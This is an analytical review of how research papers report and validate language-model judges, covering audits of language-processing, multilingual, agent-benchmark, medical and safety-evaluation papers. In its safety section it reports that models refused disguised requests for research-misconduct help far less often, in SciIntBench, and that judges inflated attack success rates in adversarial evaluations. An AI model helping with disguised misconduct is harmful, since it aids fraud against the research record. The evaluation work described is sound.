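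Papers that used a language-model judge were more likely to include human evaluation, even though human evaluation became less common as judges became more common. Among the 679 papers with a judge, 64% also had people evaluate the outputs, compared with 48% of the other 2,655, a ratio of 1.32. Dialogue and summarisation researchers are more likely than translation researchers to use human raters, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for task, year and conference. The adjusted ratio was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 1.41.

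They conclude that the growing use of judges does not mean that judges are replacing people. Schmidtová and colleagues give this view some support. They found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of papers every year since 2018, with no significant trend over the past decade. The decline in the other audit is also only just statistically significant. After the same adjustments, a paper from 2025 was 0.86 times as likely to include human evaluation as one from 2020, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.00.

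The ratio of 1.28 is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares different papers, so it can't show what the same teams would have done without a judge. Some teams probably hired raters to check the judge, since 254 of the 433 papers that used both methods compared the two. Such a team might have people score 50 outputs and use the judge for the other 5,000, whereas without a judge it might have had people score 500. The audit would record human evaluation in both cases, even though the judge had replaced most of the human scoring in the first.

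### What the audit did not count

The published audit counts only one of the five safeguards, human validation. Its prompts included questions about some of the others, but the paper doesn't report those results.

| Safeguard | What the prompts asked | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the judge and publishing its prompt | Model names, for every paper with a judge; whether the paper shows the prompt, for the 433 papers with both methods | The number of different names per conference and year; nothing about prompts |
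| Both answer orders | Nothing | Nothing |
| Judge from another developer | A list of judge models, for every paper with a judge | No count of judges per paper |
| Human validation | Whether it took place, for the 433 papers | 254 papers |
| Stating uncertainty | Significance or intervals for the agreement with people, if the paper validated its judge | Nothing |

The audit's model names are too coarse for anyone to rerun a judge. Human readers were told to distinguish GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, but neither their guidelines nor the prompts called for the date of access or the dated identifier that fixes an exact version. Chen and colleagues found that two versions of the same model can disagree widely, so a paper could name its judge well enough for the audit and still omit the information a reader needs most.

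The question about uncertainty concerned the validation result, such as an interval around the correlation between judge and human scores, not the paper's main claim. Even a complete answer would not show how many authors gave an interval for the difference between their system and its rivals.

The audit also does not show how many papers used more than one judge. It reports the number of distinct judge models at each conference, which rose from none at ACL in 2020 to 309 at ACL in 2025, but that total would be the same whether each paper used one judge or a few papers used dozens. The prompts produced a list of judge models for each paper, and a separate question covered how many judges each of the 433 papers used. Yang and colleagues have released code and data, and anyone with the lists for individual papers could count the judges and check whether they came from different developers.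 The audit of multilingual papers by Doğruöz and colleagues addresses the choice of judges more directly.

A team could list two judges without having repeated its comparison. It might have used GPT-4 to score summaries and Claude to score dialogues, or put both on a panel and published only the average. To count replications, an auditor would have to check whether two judges from different developers scored the same outputs and whether the paper reports their results separately.

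## An audit of judge choice and validation in multilingual research

The multilingual audit that Doğruöz and colleagues published in July 2026 examines papers that use an LLM judge in several languages or in a low-resource one. Low-resource languages, such as Yorùbá and Nepali, have little text and few datasets for building and testing language models. Unlike the audit of 14,171 papers, the multilingual audit reports which judges each paper used and in which languages its authors validated them.

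### The search

Doğruöz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers from language-processing conferences, journals and workshops, as it stood on 14 November 2025. Their program searched titles and abstracts for three groups of terms: "LLM" or "large language model", words such as "judge" or "evaluator", and words such as "multilingual" or "low-resource". Of the 650 papers that matched the first two groups, 49 also matched the third. The researchers read all 49 and kept 33 in which a language model judged text written by models or people.

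Ten of the 16 rejected papers used a model to label text directly, or studied something else, such as human judgments of model output. Two dealt with programming or database languages. Two were unrelated to language models and matched only because the name "Fillmore" contains "llm". The last two avoided judges on purpose, one because of self-preference and the other because judges are unreliable in low-resource languages.

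Multilingual work probably makes up more than 7.5% of research on judges, the share given by comparing the two search results, 49 and 650 papers. The search for multilingual papers included no names of languages, so a paper about a chatbot in Swahili would match only if its title or abstract also contained a term such as "low-resource". The abstract compares 33 papers with the 650, which gives only 5%. That figure is too low because the researchers read the 49 papers and excluded the third that didn't belong, but nobody read the other 601.

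### Which models served as judges

GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers. Fifteen papers used judges from a single model family, which was GPT in ten of them. Thirteen papers used only closed models, which providers can withdraw.

The other 18 papers used more than one family, but did not necessarily repeat a comparison with a second judge. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers and a small Llama model to score fluency and overlap with a reference answer, so neither checked the other's results. At most 18 papers, then, could have used this safeguard. Only one of the 33, a benchmark of Swiss legal translation, combined the verdicts of several judges into one.

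Some of these counts depend on how the researchers coded a paper. They list GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judges in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025), but those are the three models under test, and the methods section names only Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Correcting this lowers the GPT count to 25 and raises the single-family count to 16. The GPT count also includes a safety-testing toolkit that supports GPT-4 as a judge but lists only specialised safety classifiers as the judges tested. These corrections don't change the overall pattern, but each paper accounts for three percentage points. Doğruöz and colleagues did all the coding themselves, and their description of it gives no rate of agreement between coders.

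### Validation and the languages it covered

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human labels or an existing dataset's answer key in at least one language. Two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither. The counts from the appendix's paper-by-paper listing are three and seven instead, because the listing classifies one study as a consistency test and the summary counts it as no evaluation.

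In the total of 23, a paper that used a judge in 20 languages and checked it in one counts the same as a paper that checked it in all 20. According to the appendix, 15 of the 23 papers checked all their languages, three checked some of them, two checked only English and three didn't specify. So 15 of the 33 papers, or 45%, clearly validated the judge in every language where they used it.

Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that validation is "still mostly done for English only", and that researchers often skip it for low-resource languages. Their coding doesn't support the first claim, since only two of the 23 papers checked English alone. The table combines their coding of validation with their list of languages to test the second claim. As in the appendix, a language counts as low-resource if it is in the lower four of six classes in a 2020 ranking of languages by available data.

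| | Papers with a low-resource language | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 19 | 14 |
| Compared the judge with human labels or an answer key | 15 | 8 |
| – in every language used | 10 | 5 |
| – in some languages, or only in English | 3 | 2 |
| – without specifying the languages | 2 | 1 |
| Tested consistency only | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |

Papers that included a low-resource language validated their judge more often than the others (79% compared with 57%), but with so few papers the difference could easily be due to chance. However, five papers validated their judge in only some of their languages, and at least three of those checked only English or mostly high-resource languages.

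One of these, *ECoh*, a 2024 paper by Mendonca, Trancoso and Lavie, presents judges that assess whether replies in a conversation are coherent, in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. According to Doğruöz and colleagues, the paper compared the judges with human ratings only on an existing English dataset, and not in the other four languages. English was convenient because the ratings already existed, but it is also the language in which a judge's competence is least in doubt.

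On one of the paper's other test sets, a multilingual version of ECoh clearly beat all its rivals, including GPT-3.5. But in the English check against human ratings, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came out ahead and the ECoh models mostly ranked near the bottom. Human ratings could change the ranking of judges just as much in Italian or Chinese.

The other study that validated its judge only in English is Ellinger and Groh's 2025 study of how models interpret ambiguous references. GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators on 98% of its English classifications, which is strong evidence for using it as a judge in English, but the study also used it to judge Arabic, French, Chinese and Russian.

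A paper can also rely on evidence from English without comparing the judge with people. Boughorbel and Hawasly did this in 2023 with their Arabic translation of MT-Bench, and Doğruöz and colleagues rightly count that paper among those without validation.

### How judges differ between languages

Several of the 33 papers contain evidence that checking a judge in English is a poor guide to how well it works in other languages. In a 2025 study of answers based on retrieved documents, by Cruz Blandón and colleagues, an OpenAI model matched human labels in English better than its rivals did, by 6 to 8 percentage points. In German, Spanish and French, Qwen 2.5 was slightly better than the OpenAI model, and the Llama judges were 8 to 16 points behind. A team that picked its judge by testing in English would have used the second-best one for the other three languages.

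Some judge errors can't appear in an English-only test. While developing a benchmark in 2024, Raju and colleagues noticed that judges tended to prefer answers in English even when the user had asked for another language, so they rewrote the judge's prompt to prevent this.

Agreement with human raters also depends on the judging format. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages in 2024. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), averaged 0.49 for pairwise comparison and 0.31 for direct scoring. It was particularly low for direct scoring in Bengali and Odia. The rankings of systems still matched fairly well, with a tau of 0.76, so a leaderboard could be roughly right in a language where individual scores are unreliable.

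In 2025, Fu and Liu tested consistency by giving judges the same content in 25 languages. Fleiss' kappa between a judge's verdicts in different languages averaged only about 0.3, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. In any paper that compares a system's performance in two languages, a gap between the scores may therefore come from the judge. The test checks consistency but doesn't validate the judges, because it doesn't show which of the conflicting verdicts were right.

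Comparing a judge with people may also show that the judge is bad. The 23 papers that tested their judges include a 2025 study of misgendering in summaries by Sitaram and colleagues, which found a kappa between GPT-4o and human raters of 0.42 for gender assumptions, 0.14 for gender mistakes and 0.03 for overall quality. They also include a study of exam grading in which the judge's correlation with expert graders was 0.948.

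### Three papers on low-resource languages without validation

Three papers used a judge in a low-resource language without comparing its judgments with human labels or an answer key, and each had a different reason for trusting it. Duwal, Prasai and Manandhar (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text. According to Doğruöz and colleagues, the paper justified this by citing earlier work on how well leading models handle languages they don't officially support, including Nepali. That makes it plausible that GPT-4o can read the text, but not that it can judge the text reliably, since judges can make serious mistakes even in English.

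Thakur and colleagues ranked 19 models on how well they answer questions from Wikipedia passages in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá. They used a language-model judge, GPT-4o, because human preferences are seldom available. This explains why they needed a substitute, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o is a good one.

Comparing all 19 models on a single question takes 171 judgments and costs $5 to $10, so GPT-4o judged answers to only 100 questions. A simple statistical model was then trained to predict GPT-4o's ranking from cheaper measurements, such as whether an answer cites the relevant passages. The predicted rankings had an average tau of 0.909 with GPT-4o's, which means that about 95% of the pairs were in the same order. This figure, which appears in the abstract, shows only that the statistical model imitates GPT-4o well, though a hurried reader could mistake it for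 evidence that the rankings are correct. The paper's confidence intervals also describe only how closely the statistical model reproduces GPT-4o's results.

Thakur and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and mention self-preference as a known bias, but the precautions they describe are against position and length. Their finding that small models improved after training on answers written by GPT-4o and other strong models is especially vulnerable to self-preference. If GPT-4o prefers answers that resemble its own, a small model could rise in the ranking by copying GPT-4o's style without becoming more accurate. They could have tested this by using a judge from another developer or by having native speakers check a sample.

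Okewunmi and colleagues measured how typing errors in Yorùbá questions affect the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They made 48 misspelt versions of each of 50 questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, comprehension and accuracy. They used a language-model judge because BERTScore, an automatic measure of similar meaning, works poorly in Yorùbá, as the models behind it were trained on too little of the language. They describe their judge as the best model for Yorùbá, but it may still be a poor judge, and scarce training data could affect it too.

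Gemini also scored its own answers. With 40% of the characters altered, it gave itself the highest average on all three criteria, including 2.2 for accuracy, compared with 2.0 for Claude and 1.9 for GPT-4o. Okewunmi and colleagues sensibly don't claim that any model is the most robust. Their finding that heavy misspelling damages answers in Yorùbá is fairly safe, because BERTScore, which doesn't depend on Gemini, fell as errors increased. Their claim that misspelling does more damage in Yorùbá than in English is less secure, because it depends on Gemini being equally strict in both languages, which nobody tested.

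### Why 70% and 37% can both be right

The 23 papers are 70% of the 33, whereas the larger audit found that 37% of papers with a judge had validated it. The small sample can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval around the 70% is about 53% to 83%.

Much of the difference between the two audits probably comes from how they searched. Doğruöz and colleagues found only papers that mention a judge or evaluator in the title or abstract, where authors put what matters most to them. The larger audit worked from the full text, so it also counted papers that used a judge for one experiment and never mentioned it in the abstract. Judging by their titles and tasks, at least 12 of the 33 papers Doğruöz and colleagues found are about evaluation methods, and 11 of those compared a judge with human labels, as such papers normally must. Of the other 21, 12 (57%) did so. The interval around that figure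 (roughly 37% to 76%) just reaches the larger audit's result.

The two audits also drew on different papers. The larger one covered 30 writing tasks in the main programmes of four conferences. Doğruöz and colleagues covered only multilingual or low-resource research, but they included tasks of any kind and papers from workshops and journals.

Finally, their definition of validation is easier to meet. They accepted an existing answer key or published human ratings, and validation in one language was enough. The larger audit looked for validation only in papers with their own human evaluation, and required an explicit comparison with human verdicts on the same outputs. A paper like *ECoh*, which used published ratings, would count in the larger audit only if it had also collected human evaluations.

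For a typical paper that uses a judge somewhere in its experiments, 37% is therefore the better estimate of the chance that the paper validated the judge. The 70% applies to multilingual papers that feature the judge prominently, and a reader who cares about one language still has to look up whether the paper validated the judge in that language.

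## Disclosure in agent and safety benchmarks and in other fields

Few studies outside language processing count what researchers disclose about their judges. Those that do are small or count something slightly different from the five safeguards.

### A pilot audit of twelve benchmark papers

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) begins with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which one to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, the software that runs the model step by step.

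In their pilot audit of May 2026, one person scored twelve papers in a single pass. Eight of the papers had introduced agent benchmarks, and four had introduced older benchmarks such as MMLU. Each paper received 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) on five fields:

- Benchmark identity: the version, the subset of tasks, and the grader with its version
- Harness: the scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment
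- Inference settings: the model, sampling settings, number of attempts and run date
- Cost: tokens, time or money spent
- Failures: how many tasks failed for each kind of reason

A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it.

| Field | Mean, eight agent papers | Mean, four older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
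| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly blame the harness field for the agent papers' low score, since the older benchmarks have no harness. But the agent papers scored higher on that field than they did on average, so leaving it out would lower their mean to 0.36. The cost field matters more, and without both fields the means would be about 0.48 for the agent papers and 0.71 for the older benchmarks.

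The audit covers graders in general, not language-model judges specifically. On agent benchmarks, the grader is often a program. SWE-bench, for example, applies the model's code change and runs a set of tests. Its paper explains this rule clearly but received only half marks for identity, partly because it gives no version number for the grader. The schema has no item for a judge model's name, its prompt or a comparison with human labels. Reporting the exact version of the grading code would identify a judge's prompt if the prompt is stored in that code, but it would not identify which model a provider serves under an alias.

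The schema does include run dates, because an alias can point to different models over time. Several of the twelve papers report results for an alias such as gpt-4o without a date. The scores don't reflect missing dates consistently. AgentBench received full marks for inference settings although it gives no date. SWE-bench received half marks even though it states its sampling method and number of attempts, which is all that the written scoring rules require for full marks. Full marks would raise SWE-bench's overall score from 0.20 to 0.30. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor could reasonably change two or three of the scores.

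For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor found more of the relevant detail in the code repository than in the paper, particularly about the software environment. For Mind2Web, the paper had more. The comparison is doubtful for OSWorld and MLE-bench because the web versions of those papers failed to load properly and the auditor used only the abstracts. The full papers may contain the same details as the repositories.

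The twelve papers are well-known ones, not a random sample. Moghadasi and Ghaderi planned to include fifteen but couldn't read enough of the others. They say a representative audit would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor. Their means describe these twelve papers and aren't estimates of rates across the field.

They found omissions in the papers but no false statements. They therefore suggest that evaluation software save the settings of every run automatically, so that reporting doesn't depend on authors remembering them or reviewers asking. This would work well for judges too, since any program that calls a judge already has the model identifier, the prompt and the date.

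### Two reviews of medical studies

Medicine has the best counts outside language processing. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49. Both teams searched several databases and had people screen the results. A dash in the table means the review's main results give no figure.

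| | 134 studies | 49 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to January 2026 |
| Used an OpenAI judge | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Combined several judgments into one | 13.4% | – |
| Tested the judge for any bias | – | 26.5% |
| Tested for position bias | At most 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Tested for self-preference | – | 4.1% |
| Involved no human experts | – | 26.5% |
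| Did not report the prompt template | – | 40% |

None of these audits counts answer-order swaps directly, and their figures for position bias come closest. Those figures look worse than they are because they include studies that didn't need the test. In the smaller review, three of 49 studies tested for position bias, but only seven compared answers in pairs. If all three were among those seven, the rate among studies that needed the test was three in seven.

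In the larger review, 6.0% of studies used what Li, Li and colleagues call calibration, a group of techniques that includes swapping the answers, randomising their order, rescaling scores and checking for a preference for length. Anywhere from zero to eight studies could therefore have swapped the answers, assuming that the reviewers coded every swap as calibration.

In the smaller review, 36 of the 49 studies (73.5%) involved human experts, with a median of three per study, but not all of these studies validated their judge. Some experts rated the same outputs as the judge, while others wrote reference answers or looked over a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards. The 73.5% is therefore best compared with the 64% of language-processing papers that had any human evaluation, rather than the 37% that explicitly compared a judge with people.

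Neither review counts how many studies repeated their comparison with a judge from another developer. Li, Li and colleagues state that most of the studies they reviewed used models from more than one family. But only 18 of the 134 combined several judgments, and some designs of this kind use repeated runs of one model. In the smaller review, 27 of the 49 studies used only GPT models as judges. Neither review reports in its main results how many studies gave a confidence interval for their findings.

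Agreement with experts looks good in the studies that reported it. The larger review found a median of 83% in 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 in ten. These figures are probably higher than the agreement in studies that never checked, because a team that finds its judge unreliable may fix the prompt or drop the judge before publishing.

The agreement rate also depends heavily on the definition of agreement. In one of the 13 studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

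Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that would require a test for position bias even in low-risk research. A judge passes if changing the order alters its scores by less than 5%. They describe this limit as a starting point that nobody has yet tested on clinical tasks.

### Fields without a count

*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* found that 16.4% of papers named an exact model version. This is the nearest figure for software engineering, but it covers every use of language models, not just judges. Information retrieval has detailed principles for using judges but apparently no count of how many papers follow them. AI safety and alignment research also seems to have no audit of this kind.

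Such an audit would be valuable because safety research often uses judges under difficult conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial evaluations, in which researchers try to make a model produce harmful content. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their errors inflated the reported success rates of the attacks. One reason is that researchers may validate a judge on one model's outputs and then apply it to other models and defences, whose outputs read differently. The study examined judges rather than papers, so it doesn't show how often safety researchers report validating their judges.

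Three other papers from 2026 show how much the reported checks can differ, but not how common each practice is.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports its judge's weakness unusually clearly. In a pilot with 54 outputs, the judge assigned the same type of risk as the author on 45 of them, or 83.3%, with a kappa of just 0.27. The paper prints the share of the most common label, 81.5%, beside the agreement rate. A judge that gave that label every time would have matched the author on 44 outputs, only one fewer.

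The paper also discloses that the judge was one of the three models under test, that it graded 18 of its own outputs, and that the judge's prompt described the expected behaviour for each item. It concludes that the results support validating judges before use but do not support using this judge. A reader who saw only the 83.3% figure would probably have concluded the opposite.

*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research on how well judges match people and also tests its own judge, GPT-4o. GPT-4o's safety verdicts matched those of the other auditing models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus, more than 90% of the time on average. They matched those of Llama Guard 3, a specialised safety classifier, 84.1% of the time.

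The researchers then collected human labels for 152 samples and reported 98.2% agreement on safe labels. This figure excludes unsafe labels, where GPT-4o was significantly stricter than people, so the reported share of unsafe answers is probably too high. Without error rates for each method, readers can't tell whether this affects the comparison between methods.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into each final label, and validates the final labels instead of the individual decisions because small errors can accumulate. For example, if a label depends on three decisions that are each independently right 95% of the time, all three will be right only about 86% of the time.

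The six raters were the first author, three volunteers and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper reports agreement for each group and for all six together. The separate figures are important because the pooled figure includes the two language models, which may share the judge's mistakes.

### SciIntBench

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether language models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. Each of its 270 scenarios has five versions. Four request help with misconduct, ranging from Most Overt to Most Covert, and a benign version requests legitimate help. Sixteen models produced 21,600 responses.

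Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, classified each response as complying or refusing. Both returned readable verdicts on 20,548 responses and agreed on 96.3% of them. Three people also labelled a sample of about 1,000 responses. GPT-5.5 matched their majority label on 90.8% of the sample, and Opus 4.7 on 91.5%.

The breakdown by prompt type is the most useful part of the disclosure. The refusal rates are based on judgments by GPT-5.5, which the researchers chose as their main judge because it returned more readable verdicts.

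| Prompt | Refusal rate | Judges agree with each other | GPT-5.5 agrees with human majority | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 79.4% | 96.3% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Overt | 55.5% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Covert | 45.4% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Most Covert | 28.3% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| Benign | – | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

Nearly half of GPT-5.5's disagreements with people were on the Covert prompts. People found these hard too, but two people still agreed with each other on about 85% of the Covert responses (estimated from the share of unanimous labels), which is more often than GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority.

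The second judge would not have exposed the problem. On Covert prompts, GPT-5.5 contradicted the human majority on 22.3% of responses and Opus 4.7 on 23.4%, but they contradicted each other on only 7.6%. Since there are only two possible labels, both judges must have contradicted the human majority on about 19% of responses, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent. When the judges agreed on a Covert prompt, their verdict differed from the human majority about one time in five. The 19% and one-in-five figures are estimates, because the judges were compared with each other on the full set of responses but with people only on the sample.

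A reader can also use the table to test the paper's main finding, that models refuse far less often when the misconduct is well disguised. The refusal rate was 51 points lower for Most Covert prompts than for Most Overt ones. GPT-5.5 disagreed with people on 12.5% of the Most Overt responses and 3.5% of the Most Covert ones. Even if all those disagreements had widened the gap, correcting them would still leave a gap of about 35 points.

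The difference between Overt and Covert prompts is much less certain, because it is only 10 points while the disagreements add up to 29. Errors in opposite directions probably partly cancel, but the published tables don't show how many of GPT-5.5's errors were false refusals and how many false compliances. A reader could correct the rates with those figures.

The headline kappa of 0.857 between GPT-5.5 and people is somewhat inflated. Benign prompts have their own two labels, and both judges and people knew which kind of prompt they were labelling, so they could not confuse the two sets of labels. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 36%, which fits four labels rather than two. On the misconduct prompts alone, GPT-5.5 agreed with people on 88.7% of responses, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77 given that refusals make up about half of the labels.

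Meguimtsop and colleagues checked for self-preference by comparing how often GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, acting as judges, found refusals in responses from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GPT-5.5 found refusals more often than Opus 4.7, by 0.98 percentage points for OpenAI's responses and 0.10 points for Anthropic's. Any bias by a judge towards its own developer's models was therefore too small to affect the main results.

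They also print the judge prompts in full, which lets readers find problems that agreement figures would not show. The prompt for misconduct requests defines a refusal as a response that gives no useful guidance for misconduct, but it also includes an instruction to identify "complicit" refusals, which still give actionable help. A response that objects and then helps could therefore be counted as a refusal or as compliance. The judge labelled fewer than 0.3% of refusals as complicit, which may reflect this contradiction more than the models' behaviour.

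The other problem is that the 400-token limit often cut short the answers from Google's models. In some runs, the researchers asked these models to begin with a label indicating whether they would proceed. They also instructed the judge to rely mainly on that label when the response is very short. Some verdicts on Google's models may therefore rest on a one-line label instead of the text of the answer, which is the basis for other models' verdicts.

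### The Alien Space of Science

People mostly agreed on the question they were asked in SciIntBench. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a judge for a much more subjective task, comparing research reports. Their method, Alien, combines ideas from existing papers in ways that make sense but few current researchers are likely to propose. They compared Alien's ideas with those from Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and random combination. An automated system ran small experiments on ten ideas from each method and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs and chose one from each, seeing every pair in both orders.

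To check GPT-5.5 as a judge, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched 68% of the individual human verdicts, with a 95% interval from 54% to 80%. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. GPT-5.5's verdict matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

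Without the 58%, a reader might think the judge had done badly. This is why McKinney and colleagues recommend using agreement between people as a baseline. The published figures imply that even a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with at most 76% of the individual verdicts, so GPT-5.5 was not far from the best possible result on these ten pairs.

But the expert verdicts are weak evidence, because the experts' 58% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.16. The judge's 68% corresponds to 0.36. It is reasonable to conclude that GPT-5.5 was about as good a substitute for one expert as another expert would have been, but not that its verdicts were reliable, since the experts' own verdicts were not.

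The interval matters because the check included only ten pairs. At its lower end, 54%, the judge would be barely better than chance. The experts' 58% agreement with each other also lies inside the judge's interval, so the judge may plausibly agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, but this is not established. A judge choosing at random would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. Adding more pairs would reduce the uncertainty more than asking more people about the same ten.

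This information changes how a reader can interpret the paper's results. GPT-5.5 gave Alien's reports an average rank of 0.63 on a scale where 1 is best, ahead of Claude at 0.57, Gemini at 0.50 and random combination at 0.30. The gap between Alien and Claude is small, given that the judge's accuracy is uncertain and each method had ten ideas. When ten human raters scored the original ideas, Alien and Claude tied at 4.03, and random combination scored slightly higher than Gemini. Those ratings are of ideas, not finished reports, so they neither contradict nor confirm the judge's ranking.

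The expert check also covers only one of the paper's uses of the judge. In a separate tournament, GPT-5.5 compared short descriptions of ideas and chose the one that was more original while still making sense. Alien won 55.6% of its matches and Gemini won 54.4%. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the judge with experts only on reports, so its accuracy on short descriptions of ideas is unknown.
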